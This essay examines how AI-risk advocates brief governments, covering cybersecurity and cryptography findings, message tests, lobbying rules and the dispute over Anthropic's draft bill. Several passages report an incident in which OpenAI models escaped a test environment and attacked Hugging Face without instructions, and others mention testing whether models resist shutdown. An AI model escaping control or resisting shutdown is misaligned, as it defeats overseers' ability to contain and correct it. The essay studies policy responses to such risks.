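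Foreign governments also paid attention. The Bank of England's governor named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk, and the Bank was arranging an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. British security officials could use the model through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In May, American companies agreed to give the US government access to models for national-security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Testing bodies like the institute can address some of the survey respondents' complaints because they let governments check companies' claims themselves.

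Advocates who persuade security agencies that AI is dangerous also have little control over the remedy officials choose, which can be to restrict the company that raised the alarm. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, and that the company withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't reliably determine users' nationalities. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers towards Chinese models.

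### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The agencies' response to a second discovery was easier to understand and check. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer, stronger encryption.

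The NSA called the combined danger from AI and quantum computers a "significant threat". On the same day, it and two other agencies said that the AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread" threat, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So the agencies acted on information from Anthropic while the Pentagon's label was still in force.

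Trust probably mattered less here because the agencies could check the mathematics. The NSA makes and breaks codes and employs many mathematicians. The request was also easy to accept because the findings gave officials a reason to speed up a policy they already had. The United States and Britain already aimed to finish the change by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The companies also reported in private first, which avoided the problem Niels Bohr had when his well-meant approach on a secret subject looked like a leak.

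A warning about loss of control has none of these advantages. No agency can check a proof that a future system will escape human control, and there is no existing programme that officials could give more money or an earlier deadline. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) reports that the agencies' joint statement referred to "American SI companies", with SI short for superintelligence, so the word had entered official use, but in a statement about encryption.

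The companies had more trouble agreeing with the NSA on what to do next. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics describes a narrower request, to limit the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

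### Testimony, analysis or demonstration

These events suggest that demonstrations move security agencies faster than testimony or analysis, but only on the specific danger demonstrated. Mythos convinced officials that AI can find serious software flaws, but, as Segerie complained, many of them did not go on to consider other dangers from AI. The cryptography findings strengthened the case for new encryption but did little to show that AI systems might pursue aims of their own.

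The attack on Hugging Face came closer, because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and acted without instructions. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say specialists had long known such behaviour was possible in theory, and that seeing it happen prompted the response. But they ask what instructions the models were given in the test, since a badly written test could explain some of the models' behaviour.

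Officials need someone to interpret a demonstration for them. The company that ran it has a stake in the interpretation, and so does a campaign group that predicted the result. RAND, CSET or a government testing institute would be better placed to do this, particularly if its analysts had described beforehand what they would count as loss of control. Advocates who want to use the next incident could give these analysts the technical evidence early and let them brief the agencies.

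Testimony seems to have the least direct effect on these agencies, but it can explain publicly what officials cannot. A retired general can tell a committee that a danger deserves attention without revealing secrets. Serving officials can then cite his testimony when colleagues ask why they are spending time on it.

### Arguing from rivalry with China

Many people who brief this audience present AI risk as part of the competition with China. For instance, Chhabra (2025) testified to senators on Anthropic's behalf in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, called China a "fast-following adversary" and asked Congress to stop it from stealing American AI.

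Supporters say this approach suits people whose duty is to protect the country from its rivals. In the survey, misuse by adversaries was by far the most common concern. The approach also leads to requests that agencies know how to carry out, such as controlling exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of AI models. Some of these measures could reduce other risks too. If China is well behind, American companies can delay a dangerous model at less risk of falling behind, and a model that nobody has stolen is easier to withdraw.

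The best evidence for this view is the June 2025 House hearing that one member thought had frightened many colleagues. The hearing was about competition with China, but Beall also raised loss of control by arguing that the country was in two races. Nimitz Tech summarises the first as a contest for economic and military dominance and the second as a race against time to control superintelligence. The hearing shows only that some legislators will listen to this argument, and security officials might respond differently.

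Critics think talk of a race makes governments take more risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used claims about an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. The critics say that vague new terms have replaced established methods of testing whether a system is safe enough to use, and that the military ends up with less reliable technology.

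Government documents give them some support. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Biden administration had earlier told intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to experiment more aggressively with advanced models because it feared that Chinese spies and soldiers would adopt them first. But defence officials have worried about falling behind rivals for decades, and would probably have written similar policies without help from AI safety advocates.

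The prospect of a rival can increase public support for building AI weapons. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but support rose to 53% if another country was building them, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports. The companies' reply about cryptography research follows the same logic, using adversaries' progress as a reason not to slow down.

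The survey suggests that security officials don't need to hear about a race to take AI risk seriously. Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Many of those who worried about China evidently also wanted arms control. Yet they rated international coordination as the least effective of the safeguards listed. Campaigners for a treaty, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore have to show these officials how each side could catch the other cheating.

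Rivalry is a good argument for advocates who want officials to guard AI models against theft or test a weapon before sending it into battle. It is a weak argument for slowing down or banning superintelligence unless officials also believe that no country could control such a system. Beall makes that point with his second race, but the first is easier to remember. The account of the April 2026 House roundtable from Representative Min's office reports only Beall's warning that the United States could lose its competitive edge.

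## How plainly to state the risk of catastrophe

Advocates who agree about the danger of AI disagree about how much of it to mention in a first meeting. Some say at the outset that superintelligence could cause human extinction, because they fear that an official who starts with a smaller risk will stop there, as many did after Mythos. Others begin with a risk the official already accepts, such as cyberattacks or harm to children, and bring up extinction later or not at all. They fear that an official who hears the most alarming claim first won't listen to the rest.

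### Getting politicians to sign the word "extinction"

The best-known evidence for candour is ControlAI's British campaign. As García Martínez recalls, MPs and parliamentary staff predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but over 100 parliamentarians signed it.

The prediction was clearly wrong, but this doesn't show the word helped. ControlAI didn't offer a milder statement to a random half of Parliament, so we can't tell whether more people would have signed one. The episode does suggest that politicians misjudge each other's views. If an MP would sign but thinks nobody else would, they keep quiet, and colleagues may take the silence for disagreement.

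García Martínez now asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and wants much more evidence before changing a core message than a minor one. That makes sense for a group that exists to warn about extinction, but a campaigner could also use the rule to ignore any unwelcome advice.

The wording probably made signing easier. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but it doesn't itself assert that AI could cause extinction. A politician can sign that without having a view on how likely extinction is.

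García Martínez opens briefings in the same way. If a policy adviser says that AI poses an extinction risk, the parliamentarian asks how, and the adviser has to defend the claim without any scientific standing. If the adviser instead quotes the 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories, the parliamentarian wants to know why those people signed, and the adviser's authority matters less because the signatories vouch for the claim. García Martínez explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and only then describes how companies develop AI and why they struggle to control it.

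Some parliamentarians reply that company heads exaggerate to attract investment. García Martínez answers that independent scientists signed too, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to warn the public.

However, the signatories' authority supports only the statement they signed. The 2023 statement doesn't say how likely extinction is or what governments should do about it. ControlAI's next claim, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", is its own, as is its later call for a ban. Some signatories run the companies that such a ban would stop. A careful briefer should distinguish the signatories' view from the campaign's.

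ControlAI's version also drops the end of the original sentence, which listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash because people care more about the other threats or find the comparison implausible. The survey data do not clearly show such a backlash.

### Soares's argument for courage

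Nate Soares makes a more general case for candour in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), arguing that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a view and treat the view accordingly. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iranians learn to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

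One dinner is weak evidence, since Soares chose which one to describe. The official may also have been telling supporters what they wanted to hear, an objection Soares sometimes encounters.

Soares also thinks that a mild request can make an alarming argument harder to believe, because people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more. He says that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and propose stronger rules. A friend who helped write the bill took the veto as a sign that it should have been milder. Soares noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were attacking AI regulation as a brake on innovation or a gift to big companies, and concluded that they had not understood the bill as a response to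 a threat of extinction.

In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that the companies and investors who lobbied against the bill would still have opposed it. Soares answered that the bill needed a different design as well as tougher rules, and recalled thinking at the time that these changes would make it less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So the two disagree partly about what a bill is for. Soares accepts that the veto is consistent with both his account and the reader's.

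The same reader thought that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. The events of 2026 partly support this, since many members of Congress spoke up only after alarming incidents. But they also spoke up after Coxon's resignation, and Coxon's warning was extremely blunt.

Soares's other evidence comes from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI approached about seven national-security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and one had no time. Cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, while people remotely connected to MIRI, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well. MIRI asked everyone to endorse the same blunt book, so its bluntness can't explain why some groups responded better than others. The connections may have helped,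 or the most famous people may have been the busiest. Either way, an advocate can use an introduction to deliver a blunt message.

Candour also doesn't require MIRI's level of pessimism. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is not being candid if they tell a minister that everyone will die. One commenter who rejects the claim in the book's title still agreed with Soares about how to speak, and suggested that advocates find a position they can state without embarrassment, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

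In the 2023 meetings with congressional staff, Orpheus usually presented loss of control and superintelligence as part of a longer list of dangers. Orpheus had expected staff to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but many found the risk plausible. Orpheus came to regret some of this caution and would now emphasise loss of control more. Orpheus thinks that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct, but that the culture among AI policy advocates discouraged directness far too strongly.

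### When a blunt opening closes the door

The case for opening with a topic other than catastrophe is strongest in international institutions, where outsiders usually need an invitation and officials can easily stop inviting them. Dean Ball, who attended the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still* that many delegates thought it impolite, and even "a little discrediting", to talk about very powerful AI. He says they could understand the argument but denied that it was worth hearing.

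Ball gives two reasons for this. If superintelligence is coming soon, many countries' plans are badly wrong, and America leads in the resources that matter most, such as advanced chips and huge data centres. Many delegates also distrusted AGI as an American idea. A clearer explanation of the technical evidence would not remove either objection.

Other observers saw a similar change of subject. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concluded that the summit had moved the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and economic development. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says officials continued to move away from the most advanced AI while company heads talked about AGI arriving soon.

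Ball raised the subject anyway and thinks it changed at least a few minds. Ball and a colleague, Anton Leicht, had written a report for the occasion, telling foreign officials that the United States was spending a trillion dollars in a year to build superintelligence and that their countries probably had no strategy for it. The report named superintelligence openly but appealed to each country's interests and did not lead with extinction.

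Segerie describes a much more cautious case. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who didn't believe in a named risk would dismiss the whole letter, so the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA argued for naming some risks, declined to sign after two weeks of indecision, and sent its own submission.

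The joint letter may have earned its signatories some goodwill, and Segerie calls their bet defensible. But an official could read it without learning what the signatories feared, and they would have to explain that in a later meeting. Segerie admits to a similar mistake at CeSIA, which removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional.

### What message tests have found

Several studies have tested which warnings about AI persuade the public, and warnings of catastrophe tend to do badly. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans that October. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen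 messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

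The results fit *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. It found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. But a survey of what people worry about doesn't show which messages would change their minds.

The message test only ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. It also has only three messages per theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a poorly written line could have done the same to existential risk.

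Worry about jobs also doesn't necessarily lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which researchers told some Americans that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive soon. This barely changed how worried people were or which policies they wanted. However, the experiment varied the date of the threat and did not compare jobs with other subjects.

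Describing a real incident may make people take warnings of catastrophe more seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

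Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. But the first round gives reason for caution about using García Martínez's technique on conservatives in Congress. Quoting company heads may not work with them, and Engagious did not test quotes from independent scientists such as Hinton.

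Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the attack on Hugging Face, then raising catastrophe, and finishing with specific policies. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This supports starting with familiar risks when advocates want measures like these. The six did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is harder to justify without arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

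Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, as critics of candour sometimes say. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* says the research involved over 10,000 people, who remained more worried about present dangers than future ones. Institutions with limited time could still neglect one subject for the other.

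A longer conversation might persuade people more than a short message, but the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate afterwards of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public, let alone of ministers.

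All of these studies tested members of the public. Research on officials is scarce and mostly measures their opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. An official in a 45-minute briefing can ask questions instead of just reacting to a sentence, as survey respondents do. Officials also have to defend their views to colleagues and journalists, so they may be more open to the argument in private than in public.

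The message tests are more useful for predicting what constituents will ask for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that voters who worry about jobs and children will create demand for broader rules on AI. But politicians could meet that demand with laws that do nothing about loss of control. Segerie complains that child safety was the main AI risk prioritised at a recent G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration omitted loss of control.

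### How a message changes in retelling

An aide who passes on an advocate's argument may reduce an hour's conversation to two sentences, and the reasons and qualifications are the easiest parts to leave out. Suppose each person who hears that experts disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe has a 70% chance of mentioning it when they pass on the warning. If an aide tells the chief of staff, who tells the member, who tells a colleague, the colleague has about a one in three chance of hearing that experts disagree (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

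Either way of opening a meeting can go wrong when an aide writes it up. After a blunt opening, the note might say that the visitors think AI will kill everyone, without explaining why. If the visitors spent half an hour on cyberattacks before mentioning extinction, the note might say that they came about cyber security. Niels Bohr was misunderstood even more badly, since Vannevar Bush came to believe that Bohr wanted almost the opposite of what he had proposed.

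García Martínez keeps the pitch simple so that parliamentarians can repeat it. Those who support the campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and García Martínez finds that they are reluctant to speak about an argument they can't easily repeat. One line that people remember is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that its abilities emerge from training and engineers do not program them line by line. This explains why developers might not be able to predict what a system will do, but it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

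Advocates can protect an important qualification by building it into the claim. "The heads of three AI companies signed a warning about extinction" is harder to distort than "AI could cause extinction, although experts disagree", because the first sentence makes little sense without its source. A one-page summary also gives an aide something to forward, and Orpheus regretted not bringing one from the start.

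A recommendation can also reach officials without the reasons behind it. Segerie thinks officials drop such recommendations as soon as they become inconvenient, because nobody can defend them. For example, an advocate might persuade an office to support mandatory safety tests by talking only about hackers. If companies later say their models now refuse to help hackers, the office may agree to abolish the tests, because nobody there knows that the tests were also meant to show whether a model would resist shutdown.

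### Starting in different places without misleading anyone

An advocate can begin with different risks for different officials and still be honest with all of them. The advocate might first tell a security official about the attack on Hugging Face, and an education minister about children who confide in chatbots. The advocate can then tell both that developers don't fully understand or control their systems, and that this could become catastrophic as the systems grow more capable.

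It would be dishonest to tell one office that a bill won't slow AI companies down and another that it will stop them from building superintelligence. García Martínez advises against changing the message to please a party or making arguments that others can't repeat, because people notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the speaker. Advocates can check themselves by asking whether two officials who compared notes would find that they had heard different examples but the same conclusion.

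Leaving something out is harder to judge. Orpheus openly included loss of control in a list, so any staff member could ask about it. An advocate who never mentions extinction, and names a lesser worry when an official asks what worries them most, misleads that official. This is also risky, because an aide can quickly find the advocate's real views online.

The starting point also has to lead towards the request. Cyberattacks by escaped AI agents lead naturally to loss of control, whereas competition with China can just as easily lead policymakers to conclude that America should go faster. Since the attack on Hugging Face, advocates have had a concrete example that is directly about loss of control, so they no longer have to choose between an abstract warning about extinction and a familiar danger that has little to do with extinction.

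### An experiment on officials

A group that briefs legislators could test these approaches by randomly assigning offices to three versions of the same meeting. In the first, the briefers would open with the 2023 statement on extinction. In the second, they would open with a recent cyberattack and raise the risk of extinction halfway through. In the third, they would discuss only cyberattacks and other familiar risks, and answer honestly if anyone asked about extinction. Every meeting would end with the same request, such as support for a bill requiring companies to report serious incidents.

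Every office would need to get the same invitation, since a blunt one might attract only those already worried. In a separate test, the group could vary the email to see whether the word "extinction" puts offices off. The briefers should also be comfortable with each version. Soares argues that advocates who seem ashamed of their views don't give candour a fair test.

A month later, an interviewer who did not know which version each office had heard would ask the aide what the visitors were worried about and why. The interviewer would then ask the member the same questions to see how much of the message remained after retelling. The group would also record which offices agreed to a second meeting, which supported the bill within six months, and which members spoke publicly about loss of control.

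Advocates should state the risk plainly if the first version led to as many follow-up meetings as the second and left more members able to explain the risk. If the second version led to more follow-up meetings and its listeners understood loss of control just as well, advocates should start with the cyberattack. The third version might win the most support for the bill but leave nobody able to explain loss of control. Advocates would then have to decide whether the bill would do enough good on its own.

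If 30% of offices agreed to a second meeting after one version and 45% after another, the group would need about 160 offices per version, or 480 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as for the trial of introductions. ControlAI had briefed 400 lawmakers across four countries by August 2026, so a trial of this size is possible, but only across several legislatures. International institutions have too few senior officials for such a trial, and those officials may react differently from legislators.

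## Disclosure, unequal access and the costs borne by intermediaries

An advocate who can get a minister's attention has an unfair advantage, even if they are honest and word their warning well, because most people never get that attention. Personal contact also happens mostly in private, where outsiders can't check who paid for it or what the visitor asked for.

### Whom ministers meet

lgonza and a co-author counted meetings about AI in the British government's published records from October 2024 to December 2025. Ministers held at least 530 with technology companies and other supporters of the industry, or about eight a week. The science and technology department, which leads on AI, accounted for 314 of them. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 between them.

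These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 314 divided by 28 is about 11. The ratio may count the organisations present at each meeting rather than the meetings. The total is a minimum because it leaves out informal conversations and meetings with special advisers. However, some meetings may have been about data centres or government contracts, and some of the companies warn about AI risk themselves. lgonza also points out that meeting interested parties is part of a minister's job.

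Corporate Europe Observatory found a similar imbalance in Brussels in 2023, with about 6.5 industry meetings for every one with civil society or academics. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act that year, so companies had an unusually strong reason to ask for meetings. The count also leaves out meetings with junior officials, who do much of the detailed drafting.

Neither count shows who asked for a meeting and didn't get one. If companies sent nine in ten of the requests, a minister who picked among them at random would still have about nine in ten meetings with companies. Officials who want a balanced picture therefore can't rely on treating every request equally, and have to invite people who haven't asked.

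### Correcting the imbalance or joining it

An AI safety group that meets ministers makes the ratio of industry to outside voices a little less lopsided. If the British department heard 28 outside voices and 8.7 times as many from industry, another 33 outside voices would bring the ratio down to four to one. A single well-funded group could manage that with about one meeting a fortnight over the 15 months, but it would then account for more than half of the outside voices. Trade unions, or artists whose work companies use to train AI, would be no better off, and they might even lose out if the minister felt that civil society had already had its turn.

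Advocates reply that without them, officials would hear mainly from companies, and that a safety group has no product to sell. Both points are fair, but they don't make the group representative of the public. Some groups also have rich donors, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that a connection with donors can help visitors meet more senior people.

Advocates who use private channels narrow the gap in access between companies and their critics, but they widen the gap between people who have contacts and people who don't. They can limit the second effect by publishing what they ask for and suggesting other people officials should hear from, including some who disagree with them. Any resident can write to a backbencher, so that route is fairer than asking a former minister to make a call.

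### Fellows on a donor's money

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a donor concerned about AI risk, was funding the salaries of technology fellows in important Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created the year before. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI, which critics could cite as a possible conflict of interest.

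The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar complaint. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. According to the article, fellows had at times worked on policies that affected the movement's goals.

Horizon presents itself as a remedy for government's lack of technical knowledge. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes its programme, which trains technology experts and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Most of the early fellows came from AI or biotechnology. Fellows work for their host office, which can ignore their advice.

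That defence answers the charge that a donor was giving orders, but a programme that tended to choose people already worried about catastrophe would shift the advice offices get without telling anyone what to say. Whether Horizon did this depends on how it selected its fellows, and Open Philanthropy's funding of them doesn't settle the question.

The sponsorship was also only partly hidden, since Horizon publishes a list of its fellows. But a visitor who met a fellow in a Senate office could easily have taken them for ordinary staff. Fellows could fix this by naming their funder in their email signature.

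The programme has grown since 2023, and Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that in July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, was recruiting for 2027 and still offered placements in Congress. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can take this as evidence that Horizon trains public servants, and critics as evidence that its influence lasts well beyond the placement. Critics would now find it harder to argue that the fellows brought a fringe concern into Congress, because more than 160 members of the incoming Congress have spoken about catastrophic risk.

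### Anthropic's private draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies they inspect could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws.

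The draft bill dismayed many safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that it would leave people less protected than existing law. He objected in part that a judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public of leaving a dangerous model in use. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, SB 53, questioned whether the draft met Anthropic's own standard. In June the company had said it would accept a federal law in place of state ones only if the new law was at least as strong as its published framework, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026).

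Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill House members had introduced that summer. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, was critical for the opposite reason, saying the draft's rules could reach much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

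Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied two days after the leak. He said the company had publicly argued for the same ideas for months, and that policymakers had wanted to see them written as a bill. Anthropic had shared the text with a few offices already working on the subject. Cimino promised to rewrite the part on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came from California law.

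In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI commentator thezvi was not satisfied and argued that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for, even if it has left out better ideas. thezvi did welcome a provision that would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Drafting a bill for an office in private is not unusual, and ControlAI has done it too. But public criticism of Anthropic's draft got the company to promise changes within two days. Without the leak, most critics would have seen the text only after a member of Congress introduced it, when its sponsors would have had more reason to defend it. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft, so the promises remained untested.

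Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). American lobbying reports disclose how much a company spends but not the text of its proposals, so readers could not have learned from them what Anthropic's AI safety bill contained.

### What the law requires

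Lobbying laws mostly cover people who are paid to contact policymakers, and the main British register leaves out most of these paid lobbyists.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Organisations that spend over $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and employ someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying; lobbying firms that earn over $3,500 a quarter from a client | Volunteers; the names of the officials contacted |
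| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People who try to influence US policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, organisation or individual | Many agents of private foreign clients, if they register as lobbyists instead |
| US post-employment law | Former senators and the most senior executive officials for two years; former House members and many other senior officials for one | Most advice given behind the scenes |
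| UK consultant-lobbyist register | Consultants who contact ministers or the heads of departments on behalf of paying clients | In-house lobbyists; contact with MPs, special advisers and other civil servants |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | People whom a foreign government directs to influence British politics | Foreign charities and companies acting for themselves |
| UK rules on jobs after government | Former ministers, who normally may not lobby the government for two years, and senior civil servants | Most people who were never in government |

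American charities may not support candidates, and they face separate limits on lobbying. Telling every member of Congress that AI could cause a catastrophe uses none of a charity's lobbying allowance, but taking a position on specific legislation counts as lobbying. Under the test that many charities choose, the allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million could therefore spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter could go on appeals to the public to contact legislators.

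Some campaigners set up a second organisation that can lobby without a cap, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. British charities can campaign to change the law if this serves their charitable purpose, but they can't exist mainly for politics or support a political party.

A retired American general who forwards a researcher's email to the Pentagon as a favour does not have to register as a lobbyist. But if the general left the military recently, forwarding it could break post-employment rules, even unpaid. A British group that pays an American consultant to approach Congress needs advice on foreign-agent registration before the first meeting. ControlAI's own staff can brief MPs all year without appearing on Britain's register of consultant lobbyists. In most of these cases, the public learns about the contact only if someone involved chooses to disclose it.

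### What intermediaries risk

Intermediaries can lose their reputation for neutrality just by taking a job. In May 2025 Anthropic was lobbying Congress against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, which annoyed the plan's supporters in the White House. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials at a White House meeting complained that the company had hired former Biden staff, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. They complained although Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans, and months before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A change of president can turn a useful contact into a liability, and the suspicion may follow that person to their next job.

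People inside AI companies can also lose their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The three were not lobbying the government, but METR's report helped bring the attack to Washington's attention. Jacob Coxon was shaken by it and resigned from Anthropic days later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

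The dismissals followed a leak of details about how OpenAI's latest model worked, which The Information, a technology news site, published on 1 September. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another non-profit whom METR had brought in to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings at the same hour.

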